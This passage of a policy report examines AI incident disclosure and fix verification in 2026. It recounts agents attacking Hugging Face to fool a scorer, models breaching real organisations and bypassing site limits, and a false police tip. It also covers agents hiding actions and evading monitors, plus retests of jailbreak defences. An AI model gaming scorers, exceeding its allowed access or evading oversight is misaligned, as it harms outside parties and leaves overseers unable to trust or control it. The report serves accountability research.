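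The July fix also left the agents' motives unchanged, so by the previous section's classification it removed some of the means but not the cause. The evaluation that led to the breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods when the proper tools did not work.

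**What OpenAI promised.** The plan has four parts: security, monitoring, training models to behave as intended, and incident response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds some detail about what was already in force. This is how the main actions stood on 26 August:

| Action | Status given by OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Monitor the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations | Required, with wider coverage under way |
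| Call staff at any hour about severe alerts, and pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | In force |
| Keep high-risk work off the internet | Required, with tighter limits on other research under way |
| Run untrusted code in more isolated environments | Required according to the technical report, "implementing" according to the summary |
| Build a tool that can halt evaluations across the company | In development |
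| Shut down evaluations automatically if staff don't answer an alert | In development |
| Use AI models to test security continuously | In development |
| Reward agents for stopping when a task is broken or impossible | Being expanded |
| Set rules for which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop or restart a run | In development |

OpenAI gave no completion dates for these actions. The technical report lists many of them under the heading "Changes made", but the text below often describes ongoing work. A reader who saw only the headings would think OpenAI had finished far more than it had. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards. This costly step is some evidence that it took the plan seriously.

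OpenAI offers two results in support of the new safeguards. One is its claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors for its review of past activity. If the current system includes those improvements, it should do well on the same incident, so the result is weaker evidence that it would catch the next one.

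The second result is that agents' tendency to compromise systems during this evaluation can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public products. But the number of agents also matters. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a similar safeguard had cut that number 100-fold, about 7 would still have taken part, and one agent was enough to start the main message board.

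OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

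OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the events in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out or check its claims. The researchers stated these limits explicitly, but a reader who heard that independent researchers had investigated the incident could easily assume that they had also checked the fixes.

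The investigation still matters for judging the plan. OpenAI's report presents the agents as mainly trying to find answers online, but METR found that agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI's summary also describes this motive. A fix that only hid the answers would have missed much of the problem.

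METR's researchers also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside checkers. They say this affected some choices in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says that it noted in the report any removal important to the conclusions. Any outside checker would face pressure to stay on good terms with developers, and a registry would reduce that pressure if it assigned and paid its own testers, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors.

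OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its main findings about the incident. Its safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the remedies. That review took place within OpenAI's own governance, and neither METR nor Redwood tested the remedies, so the actions in the plan were self-reported, not verified as closed, when OpenAI published it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Europe's reporting rules may not cover the main model involved, so the law may not have required a report to regulators.

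### Retests of language models

Researchers can retest a public language model without an invitation, as long as they can still access it. Three studies show how much the results of announced fixes can differ.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against hidden instructions in text that a model reads. They got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most. In the original tests of most of these defences, almost no attacks had reportedly succeeded. The success rates rose largely because the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence. These were mostly research proposals, so the results don't measure how often fixes in companies' products fail.

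In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the same jailbreak on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in March and June 2023. Its success rate on the test questions fell from 78% to 31% in GPT-4, but only from 100% to 96% in GPT-3.5. Both models are long out of date, but the study shows why each model needs its own status in a registry, because two models from the same company changed by very different amounts over the same three months.

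The third study tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests computer code, after GitHub had announced a system to block insecure suggestions. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of an earlier test and found that the share of suggestions with security weaknesses had fallen from about 36% to 27%. A company could truthfully announce these figures as an improvement even though more than a quarter of the suggestions were still insecure.

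None of the three measured how many reported flaws a company had left unanswered. Measuring this would require a list of private reports and the dates researchers sent them, which a registry could collect.

### What a retest needs

A fixed test keeps the agents' room to reason and their instructions the same, as well as the questions. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more room to reason, so a retest with a smaller allowance could make a fix look better than it was. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left the specific prompt it gave the agents out of its report. Without that prompt, an outside tester could not be sure of repeating the same evaluation. If publishing the prompt would be unsafe, the developer could give it to the tester confidentially.

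The test also has to include the parts of the system around the model. For Waymo, that means remote workers. For OpenAI, it means many agents running at once with a shared service, because agents that behave well alone may behave differently after reading one another's messages. Even thousands of tests on a single isolated agent would provide little evidence of how a large group of communicating agents behaves.

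A replay tests only the known attack route, so testers should also adapt their attacks to the fix, as Nasr and colleagues did. The registry should publish the two results separately because a fix may pass the replay but fail the adaptive test.

**The number of trials needed** depends on how rare the failure is and how large an improvement the developer claims. In an invented example, a driverless car illegally passes 1 in 500 stopped school buses, and an update cuts this to 1 in 1,000. A tester would need to observe roughly 23,500 encounters before the update and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Four hours of testing in a parking lot could reveal a gross failure but could not confirm an improvement of this size.

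Records from everyday use can supply enough trials if they include the encounters that went well. Waymo could publish how many stopped buses its cars met each month, and Tesla could publish the mileage that NHTSA requested. Testers would still need an outside source of recorded failures, such as the Austin cameras. For AI agents, testers should keep logs that the agents can't change, because METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

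The version examined has to include everything that could affect the result. For a car, this includes the driving software, the settings the owner can change and the instructions for remote staff. For a language model, it includes the model itself, its instructions, its tools and any filters around it. For example, OpenAI's 100-fold improvement would not count for a research model running without the instructions and software used in the public products.

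A verified closure should expire when any of these changes, not only when the developer releases a new model. Some of the agents that got around OpenAI's July repair came from a model that had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so it had a chance to learn the behaviour before anyone repaired the service. A retest should therefore use the model that will run next.

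## What voluntary reporting leaves out

Only reported failures can be retested. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported an unusual number of failures between July and October 2026, and the dates of those failures show how long a failure can stay out of any registry. Failures that were never reported are harder to measure, and most methods for estimating them come from other fields.

### The disclosures of July to October 2026

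Hoefer dates the event, its detection and the notice to those affected separately. Publication adds a fourth date. The dates below come from the companies, their testing partner and the affected organizations, in some cases through the press. All are from 2026 except the first date in the OpenAI citation case.

| Case | Event | Developer learned | Notice to affected body | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
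| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, one not yet reached | 30 July |
| OpenAI, a real website | Unclear | Late July | Unclear | 4 August |
| Meta, an outside service | Unclear | Late July | Unclear | 5 August |
| OpenAI, file uploaded to serve as a citation | October 2025 | 25 May | No affected body named | 16 September |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | Date unclear | 18 September |
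| OpenAI, Services Australia | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic, US visa forms | May and August | Unclear | Unclear | 9 October |

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails that a minister tabled in parliament, describes delays at several stages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, but OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency. It wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI has since admitted that it should have shared preliminary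 findings sooner, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* (2026).

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the Australian government had made the breach public. The tabled messages show officials worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so the company was not solely responsible for the last two weeks of delay. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that OpenAI's review also found activity at three other Australian public bodies.

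An Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice and 9 more to tell the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A rule requiring notice within a day of discovery would have shortened the delay by about four weeks in Australia but only about one week in Philadelphia, where better monitoring would have helped far more.

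Published tallies can mix delays measured to different endpoints. The security-company executive writing in TechRadar lists 72 days for Anthropic (to detection), 84 for OpenAI (to notification) and roughly four months for Google (to public confirmation). The tabled documents give 83 days for OpenAI. From event to publication, the delays were 83 days for the Philadelphia tip, up to 97 for Services Australia and about four months for Google. The executive also says the true number of cases is over 80, compared with roughly 30 disclosed, but gives no list for checking either figure.

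### One testing mistake at four developers

The Google and Meta cases, the July Anthropic cases and the OpenAI website case came from the same mistake. Irregular, a security company that tests models for all four developers, left internet access on in a test environment that was supposed to be sealed.

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it found the three incidents the next day and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, according to NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*. Anthropic's review probably helped three other companies learn of their own incidents.

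All four developers learned of the problem within days of one another, so differences in when they published mostly reflect their own choices. Anthropic published on 30 July. OpenAI published on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, the day a news site reported it, and promised a full retrospective, according to Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*.

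Google did not publicly disclose that an AI model had breached three companies during a May test until journalists asked in September. According to Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* (2026), Google's explanation was that the intrusions did no damage and resembled a "bug bounty" programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. The comparison is weak because companies with bug bounties invite people to test them, which these three had not done. Google did make sure that the three companies knew about the intrusions.

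Without journalists' reporting, a voluntary registry might have contained only two of these four developers' cases in mid-September. This is a guess, since Meta might have published anyway, but it shows how much a registry's completeness can depend on the press.

Affected organisations were a poor source of reports. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion, and the Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic called, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Under the reporting rule described earlier, a developer risks little by staying silent when an incident is unlikely to be discovered.

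OpenAI also did not disclose some cases it knew about. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and company officials chose not to make this public, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged another intrusion, into the software library RubyGems, only after outsiders reported it.

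### Anthropic's October report

On 9 October Anthropic published a report on its models' unintended actions on real websites. Most were cases of what it calls persistence, in which a model that can't finish a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several:

- A model hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and ran its own commands there to finish the calculation.
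- Another took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query data that normally costs money.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final step of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page.

The visa forms mentioned earlier were another case. Hoefer puts the number at 20 incomplete applications, none of which the State Department processed.

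The false tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. The model wrote in the tip that the sender remembered someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and the tip never reached investigators.

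Anthropic told the police that it had ended this automated test and added a validation step for future ones. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training. Cutting off internet access, like taking away an agent's password, should be more dependable than new instructions, at least until Anthropic restores access. A registry would initially list all of these actions as self-reported.

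Anthropic says it notified every government agency involved, but it left most of the affected organisations unnamed at their request, to protect their systems. The request is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't ask those organisations when they heard about the problem or whether it has stopped. The Philadelphia case is much easier to check because the police published their own account, including the date Anthropic said it had found the tip.

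### Tens of thousands of cases under review

OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had got around monitors and other safeguards. Mother Jones, citing Axios' sources, reported that most of the results came from internal testing, were not public and had caused no known tangible harm. The tens of thousands of cases and the roughly 30 disclosures are counts of different things, so comparing them does not show that the companies had hidden more than 99% of their incidents.

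A company usually finds such cases by running software that flags anything suspicious in its records. Some flags are false alarms, others are near misses, and many may repeat the same behaviour. OpenAI, for example, found 27 summaries in which one model had inserted unrelated instructions, and published them as a single case. Anthropic's three July incidents involved six test runs, four of which hit the same company.

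The result also depends on where someone looks:

| Search | Records searched | Incidents found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | 141,006 test runs that could have reached the internet | 3, in 6 runs |
| Anthropic, wider scan | 481 million transcripts | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 122 cybersecurity evaluations | 19, in 10 evaluations |

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports the wider scan, and Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports the institute's 19 incidents. About 1 run in 23,500 led to an incident in Anthropic's first search, compared with 1 evaluation in 12 at the institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access.

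If the two companies had 30,000 flagged cases and 1 in 1,000 was a separate incident, the total would be 30, close to the number disclosed. If 1 in 20 was, the total would be 1,500. To tell which total is closer to the truth, outsiders would need to know how many records the companies searched, how many they flagged and reviewed, and how many separate incidents remained after they grouped the repeats.

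Near misses also drop out at this stage. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic says its models had used various faults in the set-up of their test environments, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. A corrective-action registry would need a record for each fault, because each one required a repair and other developers may have the same fault.

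### OpenAI's channel for staff reports

The disclosure policy that OpenAI published on 16 September lets any employee flag a possible case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The safety and alignment teams establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They then put the case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

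| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | None |

OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could combine several cases into one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It discovered some of the six cases on 25 May, 114 days before publishing them, and others 69 and 38 days before, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one of the cases discovered in May, a model had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it. The Indian Express dates the upload to October 2025, so even a report made immediately on discovery would have come about seven months after the event.

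The new targets would be a large improvement for simple cases. But complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may need to notify an outside party, have no deadline. A case like the Services Australia breach would presumably count as complex. OpenAI could set a deadline for first notifying the affected party and leave the date of the full report open.

Technical staff also decide what to publish, so an employee's report may never become public. OpenAI says its first six reports are not a comprehensive account of known cases. Regular counts of the cases staff flagged, published and rejected would let outsiders see how many are held back without learning the details.

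### Fixes that nobody announced

Sometimes a company fixes a flaw and leaves the person who found it to tell the public. In July 2025 the security executive Zack Korman noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without recording in the customer's audit log that it had opened the file. Microsoft fixed this in August. It told Korman that it would not issue a CVE identifier, because the fix reached customers automatically and it did not rate the flaw as critical. It also said it had no plans to notify customers. Customers did not need an advisory to get the fix, but the fix could not restore missing log entries, and a company that had relied on its log in an investigation would have wanted to know that the log was incomplete.

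In another case from 2025, ChatGPT's research agent could leak a user's emails after reading hidden instructions in one of them. The public account came from the security company Radware, which reported the flaw to OpenAI in June, found it fixed in early August, and heard in September that OpenAI considered it resolved.

In 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues showed that text in a proposed code change could make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal secret keys. Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500, but Guan said none of them had issued a public advisory or a CVE. GitHub described the problem as a known limitation of the design. Anthropic's documentation warned that its tool was not hardened against such attacks and should review only trusted code. Both statements imply that the behaviour was not a new flaw, although the companies had paid for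 the reports. Guan worried that customers still using an old version might never learn that they were exposed.

Nobody can tell from such cases how common silent fixes are, since the cases are known only because the finders chose to publish. When a finder accepts a bounty and doesn't publish, or when a company's own staff find the flaw, there may be no public record. Registry operators could ask developers to list every flaw for which they paid a bounty, along with its fix status. An auditor could then check the list against payment records.

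### Estimating what is missing from two lists

The overlap between two incomplete lists can sometimes show how many items are missing from both. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose database A lists 120 AI failures and database B lists 80, and 40 appear in both. A contains half of B's failures. If a failure's presence in B tells us nothing about whether it is in A, then A should contain about half of all failures, which makes the total about 240. In general,

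*N* ≈ (*a* × *b*) / *m*,

where *a* and *b* are the sizes of the two lists and *m* is the number of failures on both. Together the lists contain 160 different failures (120 + 80 − 40), so about 80 are missing and their combined completeness is 67%.

The calculation requires the two lists to be independent, but AI incident databases are not. MIT's tracker relabels the AI Incident Database's entries, so comparing the two would not help show what both had missed. The Agent Incident Registry's sources also included existing databases. Databases that don't copy from one another still draw on the same news coverage, so both are likely to include widely reported failures and miss obscure ones.

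The resulting error can be large. Suppose 100 of 400 failures made the news, and each database includes 60% of those and 5% of the other 300, for a total of 75. The expected overlap is about 37, nearly all from failures that made the news. The formula then gives a total of about 152 (75 × 75 / 37), well under half the true number. Each database would seem to be 49% complete when it was 19% complete.

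Specialised databases produce the opposite error. If one records security flaws and the other records harm to consumers, few failures will be on both lists, and the formula will give too high a total. Missed matches also raise the total. In the first example, an editor who failed to recognise 10 of the 40 shared failures would raise the estimate from 240 to 320. This is a risk when companies don't name the organisations their agents reached. Statisticians can use a third list to correct for some kinds of dependence, but adding more public lists can't reveal failures that had no chance of becoming public.

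A registry's operators could estimate what share of flaws it misses by comparing it with a separate list made for that purpose. Outside researchers could privately report 50 flaws to developers and keep their own dated record of them. If 20 of those flaws appeared in the registry six months later, the registry would be capturing about 40% of flaws of that kind. The developers should not know which reports were part of the test, because they might take more care with those. The test would still provide little information about failures that only a developer's own staff can see.

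In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with harm that reviewers had found in patients' medical records. The hospitals' reporting systems had recorded only about 14% of the harmful events. An outside reviewer could check AI developers' incident reports against transcripts in the same way, but would need access to a random sample of the transcripts.

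### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

The confidential system that inspired the Shared AI Findings Exchange has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report unsafe events to NASA, which cannot punish them. The FAA, which can punish them, pays for the system. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to the public database. They return the part of the form that identifies the sender, stamped to prove when it arrived.

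The proof has legal value. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the event or of learning about it

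The immunity is limited. The FAA can still record the violation, and accidents and crimes lose the confidentiality as well.

The system has received more than two million reports and now receives more than 100,000 a year, but NASA warns readers not to use the counts to judge how common a problem is. If 800 reports describe aircraft at the wrong altitude, this probably happened at least 800 times, allowing for duplicate reports, but nobody knows how many other crews didn't report it. A rise to 1,200 could mean that flying had become more dangerous, that there were more flights or that crews had become more willing to report. Immunity also gives pilots an extra reason to report events that a controller might have noticed, so these are probably overrepresented.

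The same caution would apply to anyone comparing AI developers by their number of registry entries.

Other features would be harder to copy. A pilot's report is difficult to trace because hundreds of thousands of people could have sent it, but among six frontier developers, a description of an unusual test could identify the company and perhaps the engineer. The FAA's promise also protects individuals, whereas a company that reports its own failure mostly fears lawsuits and lost customers. NASA's model would therefore suit a channel for developers' staff and outside testers better than one for the companies themselves. NASA also cannot order repairs. It alerts organisations that can fix a hazard, but a registry would still have to follow up on what they did.

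### What people say about reporting

Surveys can reach people who have never filed a report. Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at hospitals in South Australia. Nearly all knew their hospital had a reporting system, but only 64% of the doctors had ever used it, compared with 89% of the nurses. The barrier both groups cited most often was a lack of feedback (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses). Respondents were least likely to report near misses and harm that develops slowly, such as pressure sores.

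This favours tracking fixes, because staff who can see what changed after a report have more reason to file another. The earlier worked example suggests that companies, however, may report less if someone will follow up. An AI registry might therefore get more reports from engineers and fewer from their employers' legal departments.

In the American hospital study, administrators said that staff had not recognised about three-fifths of all harmful events as reportable. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. A clear list of reportable events would have helped with the first group at little cost.

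There is much less survey evidence on AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, uses public documents and a questionnaire to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. Only two of the six companies in the first edition, in December 2024, answered the questionnaire, though more have answered since. In the July 2025 edition, the institute found that only OpenAI, of seven companies, had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after press reports about restrictive agreements with departing staff.

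If only two of six companies respond and both say they have a channel for staff reports, the share of companies that have one could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Companies with good practices also have more reason to reply, so the answers probably make the industry look better than it is. A written policy also doesn't show whether staff use it. An anonymous survey asking engineers and testers how many failures they saw last year and how many they reported would produce evidence closer to that from hospitals.

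### Why companies stay silent

Companies and their critics give several reasons for silence, and these lead to different predictions:

| Reason | What it would predict | How it fits the 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Silence towards competitors only | Cannot explain late notice to victims |
| Security | Silence until someone fixes the flaw | Fits the unnamed organisations, but not Google's delay |
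| Liability | Less detail, and more reports under legal protection | Plausible, but untested |
| Competition | Silence about whatever might cost customers | Plausible, but untested |
| Narrow definitions | Silence about events that seem minor | OpenAI and Google both said so |

**Antitrust** is the excuse for silence that is easiest to limit, because it concerns agreements and exchanges between competitors. It cannot explain why OpenAI took until 10 September to tell Services Australia about a breach it had documented by 12 August. Even between competitors, sharing technical warnings carries only a modest risk, since the US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to cause problems. Antitrust is a better excuse for not discussing business decisions, such as whether to delay a model.

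Security concerns do not adequately explain Google's seven weeks of silence. Withholding the details of an open flaw is reasonable, but Irregular had said on 5 August that it had no open issues, and Google could have announced the breaches without naming the three companies, as Anthropic did. The affected companies may still have needed time to secure their own systems, but Google did not give that reason.

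The effect of liability on reporting is harder to assess. Companies have some reason to fear that a candid report will be used against them. Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records on its own breach, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s AI Goes Rogue and Hacks Another Company*. But one of Anthropic's July incidents exposed several hundred rows of a real company's data, while Google said its model stopped in all three of its cases. If legal risk had decided whether companies reported, Anthropic would have had at least as much reason as Google to stay silent, yet it published first.

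Competition can also encourage disclosure. In its July report, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own incidents differed. It said, among other things, that it had found them in a proactive review and that its newest model had stopped by itself. A company that publishes soon after a rival's worse news may lose little, and may even look better. The run of disclosures after 21 July fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation that OpenAI's report led Anthropic to search, which exposed the mistake at Irregular.

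The 2026 cases can't show whether companies withhold failures because of liability or competition, since a public report exposes them to both. A confidential channel with legal protection would help to separate the two. If developers reported many more failures once courts could not use the reports against them, liability had been a reason they withheld them. If they told a regulator about failures that might embarrass them but still withheld those failures from an exchange that included their rivals, competition would be the likelier reason.

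## Reporting duties and what happens when they are not enforced

California, New York and the EU have passed laws that require developers of advanced AI to report failures, including any they would rather keep private, and members of Congress have proposed another. These rules are fairly precise about when a developer must report, but most are much vaguer about fixing the failure, and few require anyone to check the fix. In October 2026 the White House told developers that they must disclose and remedy incidents, but it named no penalty.

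### The rules in force and pending

SB 53, California's law, requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident". Besides the deception case described earlier, Sidhu and colleagues list three kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
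- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for risks such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from one incident.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition. The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, with details in a voluntary code of practice. Under both articles, a serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

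| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | New state office, DIGIT | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
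| EU, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National regulator | Set by each member state | December 2027 for most systems |
| EU, general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 72 hours | New under secretary at the Commerce Department | $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | Not law |

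The reporting duty for high-risk systems was originally due to start in August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules it depends on, and AI built into regulated products has until August 2028.

The FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws by requiring developers to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. Representatives from both parties introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. The states could then no longer enforce their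 own duties, so the bill's effect on reporting depends partly on how well the Commerce Department would enforce it.

A second federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and attempts by a model to resist shutdown. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers.

### What the rules require about the fix

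| Rule | Must the developer report a corrective action? | Must anyone follow it up? | Would other developers learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | Perhaps from an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| RAISE Act | No | No | Perhaps from the state's yearly report |
| EU, high-risk systems | It must investigate and take corrective action | The regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of the report | Not routinely |
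| EU, general-purpose models | Yes | No, but the AI Office can demand information | Not routinely |
| FRONTIER Act | Not in the basic report | Auditors might | Only if Commerce told them |

A report under SB 53 must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but it doesn't have to mention a fix. The law can enforce fixes only indirectly, through the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. These frameworks explain how developers respond to critical incidents, and California can fine developers for not following them. For example, a developer that failed to retest a fix after 90 days would risk a fine only if its framework had promised that test, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

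The EU's code of practice comes closest to a corrective-action record. A company that signs it agrees to report the root cause of a serious incident and what it has done or intends to do in response. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The Shared AI Findings Exchange's draft provides for only one update, after 90 days.

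Under the code, developers still report the status of their own fixes. A developer could treat an incident as resolved once the harm stops, even if the corrective action is unfinished. Sidhu and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the Commission's template. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, although Article 55 still requires Meta to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

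The FRONTIER Act would require a basic report with about as little detail as California's and leave further contents to later regulations. The under secretary would have no power to demand documents or testimony. However, the largest developers, probably about five, would have to retain a licensed outside organisation for continuing assessment. If that organisation had to retest reported fixes, the bill would provide something close to verified closure for those developers.

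Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that laws based on the cost and computing power used to train a model miss many of the people who see failures. They want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, because a developer that releases a model's weights can't observe what happens when it runs on other people's computers. A registry would then need separate entries for the model's developer and for the companies that build products on it, since either might have to make the repair.

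### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. That fits the state's definition, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below the catastrophic level. Only the deception category could plausibly have applied, but it excludes tests designed to elicit deception and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

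The answer would probably have been the same under New York's law, because New York borrowed California's definition. The law's shorter deadline and higher fine for repeated violations don't apply to an incident outside that definition.

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, although their rules may not have covered the main model involved. If the code had applied, OpenAI would have had five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It connected its agents to the breach on 19 and 20 July, so a first report would have been due by about 25 July. The AI Office would then have learned from updates every four weeks whether the safeguards still in development in August were ever finished. GovAI points out that even the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons between developers.

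If the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 and 6 July counted as loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 9 July, two days before the breach began. But OpenAI thought its repair had worked, so the report would have been reassuring, and the under secretary would have had no duty to check. The report could have prevented the breach only if someone had read it sceptically and asked for a retest within two days.

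### "Not optional"

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, issued a statement. Its name uses the US government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", which ExecutiveGov traces to an executive order on the wording of official documents.

The statement called notifying those affected and repairing the harm "not optional" and a critical national security duty. It also said the government would not tolerate late reports or inadequate remedies, but specified no penalties, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it was unclear how the government would monitor compliance.

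The task force can't fine anyone. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, notes that the task force is not a regulator and that no federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The companies' voluntary accord with the White House commits them to finding and fixing security problems but sets no deadlines for reporting them. Other agencies may still have some leverage. Soon after the companies signed the accord, the Federal Trade Commission took steps toward legal action over unsafe AI products, and a developer that falsely claimed in public to have fixed a flaw might be an obvious target.

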